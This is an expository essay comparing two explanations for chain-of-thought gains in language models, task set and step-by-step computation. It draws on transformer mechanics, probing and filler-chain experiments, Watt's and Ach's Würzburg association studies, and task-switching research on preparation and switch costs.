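# Task set and step-by-step computation in language model reasoning: how to tell them apart

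## Two explanations for why written reasoning helps

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt leads the model to write out reasoning before giving an answer. This text is called the chain of thought (CoT), or "the chain" for short. Models that write a chain often answer more accurately than models that answer at once, especially in mathematics and symbolic logic, but researchers have not settled why.

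Wei, Wang and colleagues named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) and illustrated it with this problem: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, so how many does it have? Before the question, the prompt included one demonstration, a solved example about a man buying tennis balls. When the demonstration gave only its answer, 11, the model wrongly answered 27 to the apple question. When the demonstration also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

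Two explanations fit this result. The model may have used the written lines to compute the sum, since once the 3 was in the text, it only had to add 3 + 6. Or the worked demonstration may have put the model into a state suited to multi-step arithmetic before it wrote anything, in which case it might have done better even without the lines.

A state of the second kind is called a task set, a term from experimental psychology for a person's readiness to do one task rather than another. A model's task set determines which task it will do and how, and is the same for every item (particular question) of that task. Item-specific computation is the work the model does on the question it was asked, whether or not it writes that work out. This work is step-by-step computation when the model writes each step and then uses it for the next.

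*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason over several steps, combines the two explanations. According to the survey, chain-of-thought prompting shifts the model into a "reasoning mode", in which it uses its own written results as an external memory. But an experiment could find either the mode or the memory without the other.

### How a transformer handles a prompt

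The models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network represents each token as a list of numbers called its internal state. These states pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens, and another operation processes each token separately. The network uses the last token's state after the final layer to score every token that could come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

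After each forward pass, a selection rule picks a token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Boman (2026) explains in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that each reasoning token in a chain of thought therefore joins the history of tokens on which later forward passes depend. If the chain contributes anything to the answer, it does so through its place in that history.

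Attention runs in one direction, so each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The states of the opening tokens are therefore the same whatever text follows. The software computes them once, stores them in what engineers call the KV ("key-value") cache, and uses them to process later tokens. Commercial services rely on this reuse. OpenAI, for example, lets developers prepare the stored states for a shared block of instructions when an application starts, before the user asks anything, and reuse them for any question that follows.

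Suppose the tennis-ball demonstration comes first in the prompt and the apple question second. The states stored for the demonstration would be the same if a question about train times followed instead, so they cannot hold the 23 apples or the 3 left after lunch. They can hold a task set: these are word problems, work them through, and finish with "The answer is". States stored after the question begins can depend on its contents, so the state at the question mark may already hold the 3, the 9, or neither.

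The order of the prompt therefore matters a good deal. The instruction "Let's think step by step" usually comes after the question, so the model computes the states for those words with access to every number in the problem. Those states can't be treated as pure preparation.

One-way flow also limits how much work a model can do in sequence. Information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that it can return from the upper layers to the lower ones only when the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom. A forward pass can therefore do a vast amount of work in parallel, but only a limited number of operations that each need the result of the one before. That number is the serial depth. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Brown-Cohen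 and colleagues calculated upper bounds from 4,490 elementary operations for the smallest model they examined to 11,662 for the largest. These bounds grow with the number of layers and only very slowly (logarithmically) with the length of the text, so extra tokens that carry no results add room for parallel work but almost no serial depth.

The apple problem is well below such a limit, and some small models can do its arithmetic without writing out any steps. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on bare sums that they had to complete in a single forward pass. On sums of the form A − B + C, the form of the apple problem, Llama-3-8B was right 29.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, its successor of the same size, was right 97.7% of the time. Training presumably explains the difference. A chain may therefore help with a sum that the network is deep enough to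 do unaided but has not learned to do reliably.

### What can happen before the first written word

The first written word is a poor place to separate evidence of preparation from evidence of computation, because both may occur before it. By the end of the prompt, the model may have a task set, which is the same for every question, and may also have done unwritten computation specific to the item. It then writes out its steps, with more unwritten computation at each token.

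Mamidanna and colleagues separated task-general from item-specific work inside a single forward pass. Using sums of the form A + B + C, they replaced each token's state in the lower layers with an average over many other sums that had the same token in the same place. The average keeps what the sums have in common and removes any information the token had picked up about the other numbers. Llama-3-8B still worked with the replacement through 15 layers, nearly half the stack, but failed abruptly at 16. After the replaced layers, the last token needed to read the other tokens in only two layers and could then finish the sum alone. With both restrictions, the network reproduced 99.5% of the full network's correct answers. So the lower layers did work that suits any sum of this form, and the higher layers worked on the particular numbers, without any written steps. The division was less clean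 for A − B + C, where the same restricted network kept only about 31% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers.

Larger models can do much more without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes. It also estimates that the length of task frontier models can complete at this success rate doubles every 373 days, with a wide uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days.

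Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, measured how well a model's eventual answer can be predicted before its chain of thought begins. They tested five small models on four kinds of two-choice question, using a probe, a simple formula that predicts the answer from the model's internal state at the last token before the chain. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing. On three of the tasks, the AUC was above 0.9 for nearly every model. A task set cannot account for this, since the answers differ from item to item. On the fourth task, logical deduction, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. This was also the task where the chain generally helped most. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction rose from 65.4% without a chain to 89.6% with one, while its accuracy on spotting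 anachronisms rose only from 87.4% to 87.8%.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models by changing their internal activations during the run. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction often flipped the answer. However, they pushed at every token after the prompt, including those in the chain, so the flips do not show that the state at the end of the prompt determines the answer by itself.

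A probe can also find an answer that the model has not decided on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed Qwen3.5-4B on a synthetic task just before its chain of thought named a wrong candidate. The probes identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time. A probe may therefore detect the next word rather than the conclusion. At the end of the prompt, before any chain, the probe did no better than chance on the final answer (17.8% against 18.0%), yet the model answered 98.7% of the questions correctly after writing a chain. The model seems to do the item-specific computation for this task during the chain, although a probe can miss information that is present.

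In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) gave LLaMA 3.1 8B prompts that asked for an immediate answer. At the end of each prompt, they rotated one of the model's internal states once, to point in a new direction. Mean accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% when they built a separate direction for each question, but stayed at 46% when they used the average of those directions across each task.

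I would be wrong to read the 85% as knowledge that the model already had.

The researchers used the correct answers to build each direction, and the model then wrote about 19 tokens on average, including short steps on arithmetic. The flat 46% is also limited evidence, because the direct prompt already stated the task and more task information could add little.

### How a task set could help

If the worked tennis-ball demonstration creates a task set, the set could raise accuracy on the apple problem in two ways. The direct effect is any gain that occurs even when the text between question and answer stays the same, for instance when the model has to give a number at once. The indirect effect is any gain that occurs because the set leads the model to write "23 − 20 = 3", which then helps it reach the right answer. If the gain is indirect, both explanations are true, because the prompt prepared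 the model to compute in writing.

The division comes from causal mediation analysis, which *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes as splitting a total effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies a similar causal model to language models, with instruction, chain and answer as the variables. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports both parts for hints, which are clues in the prompt that favour one answer. The direct effect was usually larger for one type of hint, while the effect through the chain was usually larger for another. A hint concerns a single item, so it is not a task set, but the same method works for both.

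### Why the usual comparison cannot decide

Most evidence on chain of thought compares a prompt that asks for reasoning with a prompt that asks for the answer alone. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Mehrafarin and Konstas found that LLaMA 3.1 8B got 9% right with the direct prompt and 85% with the reasoning prompt. But at least three things changed at once. The direct prompt told the model not to show steps, while the reasoning prompt described it as a step-by-step reasoner. The output also grew from about one token to 179, and it now included intermediate results. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that such gains alone do not show whether the visible text, the added computation or the hidden states made the difference.

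Models are also often free to reason in writing before giving a "direct" answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this. They therefore measured gains against two baselines. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they also wrote the start of the reply themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 percentage points from chain-of-thought over its requested answers and 16.0 over its forced ones. A test of task set needs something like the forced answer, though Ariel and colleagues warn that starting the reply can change how some models respond.

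They also tried five demonstrations that showed answers without working, which is a very plain way to set a task. On GSM8K, these raised the accuracy of forced answers by 2.87 points on average but lowered that of requested answers by 5.67 points. The drop probably occurred because the demonstrations nearly stopped the models from reasoning unprompted, as the share of long requested answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. One prompt can evidently have direct and indirect effects of opposite sign. The demonstrations helped a little when the text was held short, perhaps partly by showing the answer format, but they hurt accuracy when the models were free to write out steps and mostly didn't.

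A more informative experiment keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the text between the question and the answer. Boman proposes comparing the model's answers when it responds directly and when it is given its own trace (its reasoning text), a correct trace from another source, a slightly corrupted trace, or an irrelevant trace of equal length. Other experimenters cut the trace short or replace it with filler tokens, such as dots or counting, that carry no information about the question.

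A chain from another question is hard to interpret because a model can use the extra tokens for computation it doesn't write out. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on synthetic arithmetic problems, pairing each problem with the working of a different one. (*Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes the same swap for maze problems.) The arithmetic models never wrote valid working, but they solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. At fifteen operations they got about 20% right, only slightly better than the roughly 15% they would get by always answering zero, while a model trained on correct working got 98.8%. The unwritten computation was evidently not enough for problems with many operations. A model that sees another question's chain only in its prompt, without such training, may behave differently.

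The table below shows how much each explanation, on its own, predicts written reasoning will gain over a forced direct answer. The middle row covers only unwritten work that the model does while processing the chain's tokens, because a forced answer already benefits from any work finished by the end of the question. The predictions also assume that the replacement text doesn't disturb the task set, though a row of dots might.

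| Source of the gain | Filler replaces the chain | Chain cut short | Chain from another question of the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set, direct effect | Gain stays | Gain stays, wherever the cut falls | Gain stays |
| Unwritten item-specific computation | Gain stays where the work can run in parallel | Gain shrinks with the number of tokens lost | Much as with filler: gain stays on short problems and fades on long ones |
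| Step-by-step computation | Gain disappears | Gain shrinks with each needed step lost | Gain disappears, and the answer may fit the other question |

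## Watt's word-association experiments, 1904 to 1906

Henry Watt, a Scottish psychologist who worked at the University of Würzburg in Germany, wanted to separate the effect of a task from the effect of the word it is applied to. *The Problem of the Task* (Wendt, 2020) uses the word "apple" to explain his experiments. A person asked to name a broader class will probably say "fruit", while a person asked to name a whole that the apple belongs to is more likely to think of a tree. Watt's aim is close to separating a language model's task set from its work on a particular question.

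Most psychologists of the time explained thinking by association. They held that ideas that have occurred together tend to bring each other to mind, so the strongest link from "apple" decides what comes next. But the links from "apple" are the same whatever the instruction, so the theory had trouble explaining why people answer "fruit" under one instruction and "tree" under another. Oswald Külpe, who led the Würzburg group, had written in 1893 that people's responses in timed experiments depend on how they have prepared. In *Thinking* (1951), a critical history of the field, Humphrey traces Watt's work to that remark. Watt published his results in German as *Experimentelle Beiträge zu einer Theorie des Denkens* (1905), which also circulated as a separate volume dated 1904, and summarised them in English in *Experimental contribution to a theory of thinking* (1906).

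### The tasks and the four stages

Watt used six tasks. On seeing a noun, the observer (the person tested) had to name a class it belongs to, an example of it, a whole it is part of, a part of it, another member of the same class, or another part of the same whole. Six observers completed 3,253 trials, 1,362 in the summer of 1902 and 1,891 the following winter. Most of the observers, including Külpe, were trained psychologists.

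At the start of each trial, the observer looked at a plate that covered a printed word. Watt called "now", waited about two seconds and pulled a cord to uncover the word, which started a clock that measured thousandths of a second. The observer answered into a funnel, and the sound stopped the clock. He then described what he had experienced.

For the winter series, which supplied most of his results, Watt had about 500 nouns printed and divided them among the tasks. His German paper describes this division, whereas in Humphrey's summary Watt used the same words under different tasks. The part and whole tasks received mainly names of objects, while the others also received abstract nouns and a few proper names. Differences in results between two tasks may therefore be partly due to the different words.

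Watt divided a trial into four stages: the preparation, the appearance of the word, any search for an answer, and the answer. Nobody can watch all four closely at once, so he ran extra series in which the observers concentrated on a single stage. In one series, for example, they might report only what went on before the word appeared. Watt claimed that this gave more careful reports.

The reports on preparation were fairly consistent. At the start of a series, observers repeated the name of the task to themselves and perhaps thought of a few examples. By the second or third trial they said it only once, and later they stopped. Only a fixed gaze and a faint feeling of expectation remained, yet most answers still fitted the task. Observer 1 gave between 85% and 100% correct answers on every task. Others were less reliable, and one gave only 35% correct answers when naming wholes.

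Watt also looked for signs that observers thought of the task again after the word appeared, but rarely found any. In a typical report, an observer who had to name another member of the same class saw "copper", understood it and said "lead" involuntarily, in 923 milliseconds. Watt concluded that a task adopted during preparation is enough for a correct answer.

Watt's favourite proof was an observer who saw *Löwe* (lion), blurted out *Möwe* (gull), and only much later thought of the class "animal". Watt conceded that the two words rhyme in German, so the answer could have come from the sound alone, which makes the copper example better evidence.

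### How the task changed the answers

Humphrey gives figures for observer 1's simple responses, in which he went straight towards one answer. With "name a whole", 76% came with no intermediate experience, 23% followed a visual image, and 2% followed a word image or a thought that he could not analyse further. With "name an example", the figures were 68%, 21% and 11%.

Chance could easily produce the eight-point gap between 76% and 68%, because Observer 1 did fewer than 100 winter trials on each task. Other differences were much larger. When the task changed from naming a class to naming a part, one observer went from having hardly any visual images to having them in half his responses, and another went from 50% to over 90%. These differences are too large to dismiss as chance, but the part task also used mostly names of objects, and an object such as a wagon is easier to picture than a concept.

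The response times do not depend on the observers' descriptions of their own minds. But a task might seem fast only because its words had strong associations, so Watt tried to rule this out. He reasoned that people give an answer faster the more often they have given it before, and that the answers one person has given most often are likely to be common among other people too. He could then use how common an answer was among his observers as a rough measure of the strength of the association, and compare tasks within groups of equally common answers.

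Watt's mean times for observer 1, in milliseconds, were as follows:

| Task | Answer given by all three observers | Answer given by two | Answer given by observer 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a class | 1,012 | 1,517 | 1,874 |
| Name an example | 1,627 | 1,510 | 2,169 |
| Name a whole | 1,251 | 1,549 | 2,163 |
| Name a part | 1,263 | 1,563 | 1,653 |

Common answers were usually faster. Across all observers and tasks, the mean time rose from each level of commonness to the next less common one in all but 6 of 48 comparisons. The task also affected the speed of equally common answers. When observer 1 gave an answer that nobody else gave, he took about 1.7 seconds to name a part and 2.2 seconds to name a whole, but for answers that others shared, his times for parts and wholes were almost identical. Watt averaged over the observers and found that the tasks differed at each level of commonness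 in much the same way as they did overall. He concluded that the task changes the speed of an answer independently of the strength of the association.

Watt's method is ingenious, but his measure of how common an answer was is crude. For four of the tasks, "common to all" meant common to three people. All three answered "boot" with "clothing", yet two of them took more than two seconds. Watt explained that they agreed because the task left practically no other answer open. If he was right, how common an answer is depends partly on the task, so grouping answers by commonness cannot isolate the task's effect.

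Watt concluded that a task, once adopted, works mostly unnoticed but comes back to mind when something goes wrong. It favours some associations and holds back others, but it needs associations to work on. Humphrey's summary was that "the operation of both task and reproductive tendency are necessary for thinking", where "reproductive tendency" means the tendency of one idea to call up another.

### Ach's hypnosis experiments

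Narziss Ach, who worked in the same laboratory, reached a similar view in a 1905 book. He proposed that a person's aim creates "determining tendencies", which work outside awareness to steer thought towards answers that fit the aim. His later lecture *On Volition* (Ach, 1910) gives a simple example. Between 80% and 90% of educated adults who hear "mother" think at once of "father", but if they intend to find a rhyme, they think of a word such as "brother".

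Ach used hypnosis to set a task that the person would not have in mind later. According to Humphrey, Ach told a hypnotised subject that he would see two cards with two numbers on each, and that he should give the sum for the first and the difference for the second. Ach woke him, chatted for a few minutes, then held up a card with 6 and 2. The subject immediately said "eight". He also gave the difference for the second card immediately. When asked about the first answer, he said he had simply felt a need to say eight.

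The numbers 6 and 2 could equally have produced 4 or 3, so the answer also depended on the instruction, apparently without the subject knowing this. The separation is cleaner than in most of Watt's experiments, because the task was set well before the numbers appeared and could not have contained the answer. Ach also ran control experiments, but the claim that the subject was unaware of the instruction still depends on the subject's own account.

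Ach then tested a person's intention against a trained association. People first read lists of nonsense syllables aloud until one syllable brought the next to mind. Later they saw a syllable from the list and had to rhyme it or swap two of its letters. They took longer when the trained link was stronger, and Ach used this delay to measure how much resistance the intention had to overcome.

Kurt Lewin, another German psychologist, repeated this kind of experiment and came to doubt that repetition created the resistance. *Associations do not energize behavior* recounts that his participants practised rhyming some syllables and rearranging others. When a syllable from one task appeared in a block of the other, they responded very slowly and sometimes gave the old answer, even after only eight practice trials for each task. Lewin concluded that the interference came from a readiness to reproduce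 what they had practised, which is itself an intention. If so, some of what Watt and Ach counted as the strength of an association was a second task set.

### Objections

Wilhelm Wundt, founder of the first psychological laboratory, attacked the Würzburg method in 1907. He argued that nobody can solve a problem and watch himself solving it at the same time, and that an experimenter who questions people about their thoughts may suggest the answers. Humphrey rejected most of Wundt's case because the observers were describing their thoughts from memory, but he thought Wundt might be right about suggestion. He also noted that neither Watt nor Ach used a fixed list of questions, so nobody could repeat their interviews exactly. Watt tried to keep his observers ignorant of what he was testing, but he probably could not have done so with Külpe. Later experiments measure preparation by speed and errors,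 without asking people to describe it.

Another weakness is that Watt gave the same task many times in a row, which allowed observers to prepare an answer as well as a task. One observer had to name a class for "mustard", "tobacco" and "honey" on three successive trials. He answered "fruit" every time, although it had little to do with the words, and his response times fell from 1,530 to 1,181 to 819 milliseconds. According to Wendt, Otto Selz, who continued the Würzburg work, dealt with this in 1913 by changing the task on every trial, so that most people would have to find a solution instead of repeating a prepared one.

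Humphrey's main objection was that Ach's determining tendencies explain nothing. The evidence shows that a purpose can guide a person's thought after they have stopped thinking about it. Ach added an unobservable agent between the purpose and the response, and could not say what it was.

Humphrey argued against Watt that task and association cannot both be necessary. Watt acknowledged that a strong association sometimes produces a wrong answer despite the task, so it is unclear why an association should need a task to work. A task can also work without an existing association. Someone told to lift the right forefinger when the letter E appears will do it the first time, even though they have never associated that letter with that finger.

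Humphrey also found one of Watt's arguments circular. Watt had found that observers searched in more than one direction, or said something other than what they intended, in the same share of trials whatever the task. He inferred that this share depends on how many associations a word has, which the task cannot alter, and concluded that task and association are separate. But he had already assumed they were separate when he said that the task could not alter the associations.

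These objections weaken the theories much more than the basic finding. People do give different answers to the same item after different instructions, often without recalling the instruction, and Ach's card experiments show this without comparing word lists. Humphrey credited Watt and Ach with bringing the direction of thought into the laboratory, under better controls than anyone had used before. Neither could say why a task keeps its influence. *Movement and Mental Imagery* reports that Watt regarded the idea of the task as simply a stronger motive than other ideas, and admitted that he did not know its physical basis. In a transformer, the stored states partly explain why this influence lasts.

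The finding is also limited to very short tasks. Getting from "copper" to "lead" takes about a second and may need only one retrieval from memory, so the finding is not evidence that preparation would be enough for a problem with fifteen operations, where each result depends on the one before.

Some of Watt's trials involved an intermediate step. An observer asked for another member of the same class as "lark" might first think "songbird" and then ask himself what other songbirds there are. The unspoken "songbird" served the same purpose as the written "23 − 20 = 3" in the apple problem. But observers often found an answer without an intermediate step.

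The hardest task was to name another part of the same whole, which presumably requires thinking of the whole first. One observer, whom Watt considered especially careful, reminded himself of the task in 23 of his 74 trials on it, compared with 9 of 81 when he had to name another member of the same class. Most of the reminders came after a mental picture that had probably distracted him. He still got only 58% of the answers right, compared with 80% on the class task.

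## Preparing a task without performing it: task-switching experiments

Task-switching experiments avoid Watt's long runs of a single task by making people change between two simple tasks every few seconds.

Arthur Jersild ran an early task-switching experiment in 1927. People worked down a list of numbers, adding 6 to every number, subtracting 3 from every number, or alternating between the two. In such comparisons, people take longer on the mixed list. But a mixed list also makes them keep two sets of rules in mind, as Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010) point out in their review *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, and that alone could slow them down. Most later experimenters have therefore used a single list in which some trials change the task and others repeat it.

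### One cued trial

In *Reconfiguration of Processing Mode Prior to Task Performance* (Meiran, 1996), the participant first sees an empty grid of four squares. Then a pair of arrows appears as a cue. If the arrows point up and down, the participant must report whether the coming stimulus is in the top or bottom half of the grid. If they point left and right, the participant must report whether it is in the left or right half. After a delay, called the preparation interval, a small face appears in one of the squares and the participant presses one of two keys. One key means "up" in the first task and "left" in the second, and the other means "down" or "right".

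A face at the top right therefore requires one key if the task is up or down and the other key if it is left or right. The arrows don't show where the face will appear. During the preparation interval, the participant knows the task but has no item to perform it on, so whatever they prepare has to work for all four positions.

A trial is a repeat trial if the previous trial had the same task, and a switch trial otherwise. The switch cost is the average response time on switch trials minus the average on repeat trials. Experimenters calculate a switch cost in errors the same way.

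### What more time to prepare does

In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, Rogers and Monsell (1995) used a fixed task order instead of a random cue. They showed pairs of characters such as "A7", which moved clockwise through four positions on a screen. In the top two positions, people judged whether the digit was odd or even, and in the bottom two, whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. The task changed on every second trial, so people always knew which task was next and could start preparing as soon as they had answered.

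According to Meiran, the switch cost fell when Rogers and Monsell lengthened the interval between a response and the next stimulus from 150 to 600 milliseconds, but a further increase to 1,200 made no significant difference. A large switch cost remained. Rogers and Monsell also ran an experiment with four trials of each task in a row. People were slow only on the first of the four, so performing the task once evidently had an effect that more than a second of preparation did not.

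A longer interval gives people more time to prepare, but it also gives the previous task more time to fade. Meiran separated these effects in two experiments by keeping the time between a response and the next stimulus at 1,848 milliseconds and varying only when the cue appeared, either 216 or 1,716 milliseconds before the stimulus. In the first experiment, the earlier cue reduced the switch cost, but the reduction was only marginally significant. Meiran attributed this to participants who had carried on with the old task, which often produced no error because some stimuli, such as a face at the top left, required the same key under both tasks. He then ran a longer experiment in which half the participants saw mostly stimuli that required different keys for the two tasks. This time the reduction was clear (p < 0.0001), and fading could not explain it because the old task always had the same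 time to fade.

Another of Meiran's experiments gives the simplest figures, although in this one he did let the total time vary. Ten people each did 600 trials:

| Preparation interval | Switch trials | Repeat trials | Switch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ms | 733 ms | 626 ms | 107 ms |
| 1,632 ms | 556 ms | 506 ms | 50 ms |

The extra second and a half cut the switch cost by about half. It made people 177 milliseconds faster on switch trials and 120 milliseconds faster on repeat trials, even though on repeat trials they had just used the same task set. About two thirds of the benefit on switch trials was therefore not specific to switching. People may have gained a little by being more alert, but Kiesel and colleagues report that warning signals with no information about the task have much smaller effects than task cues.

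In a short review called *Task switching*, Monsell (2003) also reports that a chance to prepare generally reduces the switch cost but does not remove it. Psychologists call what is left the residual cost.

### Why a cost remains

Rogers and Monsell proposed that people can complete only part of the change in advance, and that a stimulus must trigger the rest. Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans gave a more detailed account in 2001. In their model, as summarised by Kiesel and colleagues, a person can replace the old goal with the new one before the stimulus appears, but loads the rules that link stimuli to responses only afterwards. If this is right, people never have a complete task set before they see the stimulus, and a measurement taken at the end of the preparation interval would miss part of it.

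Allport, Styles and Hsieh had suggested in 1994 that the switch cost is instead a carry-over from the previous trial, because the old task set is still active or people are still suppressing the one they now need. Meiran illustrates a version of this idea with a swimmer who puts on flippers after a few strokes and then has to run in them. Two findings support carry-over. The switch cost falls when experimenters lengthen the gap between a response and the next cue while keeping the preparation interval the same. Allport's group also found a cost when people switched from a hard task to an easy one but not the other way round, which makes sense if doing the hard task requires suppressing the easy one.

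However, Rogers and Monsell found that longer intervals reduced the switch cost only when the interval stayed the same throughout a block of trials. When it varied at random, the cost did not fall, although passive fading should have reduced it just as much. Meiran was not convinced, because a fixed interval also helps people predict when the stimulus will appear. The two explanations are compatible, and Monsell concluded that carry-over and the time taken to change task set both contribute to the cost.

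Ritske De Jong offered a third explanation in 2000, the "failure-to-engage" hypothesis. He argued that people can prepare fully for a switch but sometimes don't do it. The residual cost would then be an average over trials with complete preparation and trials with none. In symbols,

F(t) = p × P(t) + (1 − p) × U(t)

where F(t) is the proportion of responses that people have made by time t on switch trials with a long preparation interval, and p is the share of those trials on which they prepared. P(t) is the same proportion for fully prepared trials and U(t) for unprepared ones. De Jong estimated P from repeat trials with a long interval and U from switch trials with a short one.

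Meiran's table gives an example, if we treat his geometric means as arithmetic means. Prepared trials take 506 milliseconds and unprepared trials 733, so for the average to be the observed 556, p must be (733 − 556) / (733 − 506), or 0.78. People would then have prepared completely on 78% of switch trials and not at all on the other 22%, and the 50-millisecond switch cost would be 22% of the full 227-millisecond difference.

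Testing the hypothesis requires checking whether the same p also fits the whole spread of response times, because some value of p will produce any average between 506 and 733 milliseconds. Suppose people have answered by 600 milliseconds on 80% of prepared trials and 30% of unprepared ones. With p at 0.78, they should have answered by then on 69% of switch trials. If people instead prepared partially on every trial, their fast responses would be slower too, and the mixture would fit badly. *A critical test of the failure-to-engage theory of task switching* (Brown, Lehmann and Poboka, 2006) describes a stricter prediction. If a response at 650 milliseconds, for example, is equally likely on prepared and unprepared trials, it must be equally likely in every mixture of them, so the curves for all values of p should cross there.

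The formula fitted De Jong's own data well, and it also fitted Rogers and Monsell's data when Nieuwenhuis and Monsell reanalysed them in 2002. Nieuwenhuis and Monsell also paid people to respond quickly, but they estimated that this barely raised the share of prepared trials, so lack of effort is probably not the main reason for failures to prepare. In 2007, Verbruggen and colleagues removed the cue after a fraction of a second (64 milliseconds in one case), which shrank the residual cost and sometimes abolished it. Other researchers who used brief cues still found a substantial residual cost.

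The formula's weak point is that it uses repeat trials to represent fully prepared ones. Kiesel and colleagues note that people are slower on repeat trials in a mixed list than in a list with only one task, so they can hardly be perfectly prepared on repeat trials.

An experiment by Lien and colleagues (2005) suggests that people may prepare completely for part of a task. Each of their tasks had three rules, such as "left key for a triangle". For each participant, one rule per task showed no switch cost, while the other two showed large costs even after more than two seconds of preparation. Similarly, Watt's observer who answered "fruit" three times running may have been ready for only one of the task's answers.

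### Two challenges

In 2003, Gordon Logan and Claus Bundesen questioned whether the idea of a task set is needed to explain the results of cued experiments. Meiran's procedure has two cues and four positions, which make eight combinations, each with one correct key. A participant could learn the eight combinations and look up the answer from cue and stimulus together, without adopting a task set. On this account, people are faster on repeat trials because they have just seen the same cue and recognise it sooner. A longer preparation interval helps because they have usually finished reading the cue by the time the stimulus appears.

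The account can predict a residual cost because reading a cue occasionally takes a long time. In one experiment by Schneider and Logan with an interval of 800 milliseconds, the formal model predicted a cost of 46 milliseconds, and the observed cost was 58 milliseconds.

To test this, researchers gave each task two cues. Mayr and Kliegl, for instance, used the letters G and S for a colour task and B and W for a shape task. Going from G to S changes only the cue, whereas going from G to B also changes the task. Mayr and Kliegl found that a new cue slowed people down even when the task stayed the same, and so did Logan and Bundesen. Some of the 107 milliseconds in Meiran's table may therefore be the time it takes to read a new pair of arrows. Mayr and Kliegl found that changing the task as well slowed people down further, but Logan and Bundesen did not always find a substantial difference.

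Later evidence mostly favours a task set. Gade and Koch (2007) trained people with two cues and then swapped the cues' meanings. Some stimuli needed the same key under either task, so their answers did not change. If people had been looking up the answer for each combination of cue and stimulus, the swap should not have affected these stimuli, but people got slower on them too. Kiesel and colleagues conclude that reading the cue accounts for part of the usual switch cost, and that changing task normally contributes as well.

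The other challenge concerns what people do when they prepare. Altmann (2004), in *Advance Preparation in Task Switching*, compared preparation intervals of 100 and 900 milliseconds. The longer interval reduced the switch cost, as usual, when the same people experienced both intervals, but not when each person experienced only one. In a version where people had to remember the cue over several trials, those with more time were faster overall, but by the same amount on switch and repeat trials. Altmann inferred that people activate the task they need on every trial, and that there may be no special process for switching.

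Altmann and Gray later suggested that people prepare faster or slower depending on how much time they expect to have, and misjudge that time when the interval varies. Monsell and Mizon did not find the pattern this predicts, so the explanation is uncertain. But other experiments also point to general preparation. Dreisbach and colleagues (2002) used four tasks and cues that gave the probability that each would come next. People responded faster when the task was a likely one, whether or not it was a switch from the previous one, and the switch cost stayed the same.

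People may still prepare, but the switch cost is a poor measure of how much they do. It is the difference in performance between switch and repeat trials, so it leaves out any preparation that helps both equally.

### Removing the performance

After an ordinary trial, a person has both prepared a task and performed it, so the cost of switching to another task could come from either. In 2003, Schuch and Koch tried to separate the two by playing a high or low tone with each stimulus to signal whether to respond. The usual switch cost appeared after trials on which people responded, but not after trials on which they withheld the response. Schuch and Koch concluded that choosing a response interferes with the next task and that preparation alone does not.

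Yamaguchi and Swainson (2025) discuss two objections to that conclusion in *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?* One is that people may not bother to prepare when many trials need no response. But longer preparation intervals reduced the switch cost in Schuch and Koch's experiments, so their participants apparently did prepare.

Lenartowicz, Yeung and Cohen (2011) raised the other objection in *No-go trials can modulate switch cost by interfering with effects of task preparation*, arguing that the signal to withhold a response may itself disrupt the task set. They therefore used cue-only trials, in which the cue and preparation interval are followed by the next trial's cue, with no stimulus or signal to stop in between.

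The switch cost returned, and with preparation intervals of 350 milliseconds it was 75 milliseconds after cue-only trials and 78 after completed ones. With intervals of 1,250 milliseconds, it was 25 milliseconds after cue-only trials and 53 after completed ones. These figures suggest that the cost fell more after cue-only trials as the interval lengthened, but the researchers didn't test this.

Cue-only trials are much better than withheld-response trials for separating a task set from item-specific computation, because participants see no item and so have no answer to work out. Participants who withhold a response have still seen the item and may have worked out most of the answer before stopping.

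Swainson, Martin and Prosser then asked in 2017 how much of the task set people need to have prepared for a switch cost to occur. A full task set should include both which task to do and the rules for answering, such as which key goes with which colour. In one experiment, they changed the keys at random on every trial and showed the new arrangement only after the stimulus appeared. On a cue-only trial, participants therefore knew they were going to judge colour but could not know which key to press. There was still a switch cost on the next trial, so identifying the task was apparently enough to produce one, even without the rules for answering.

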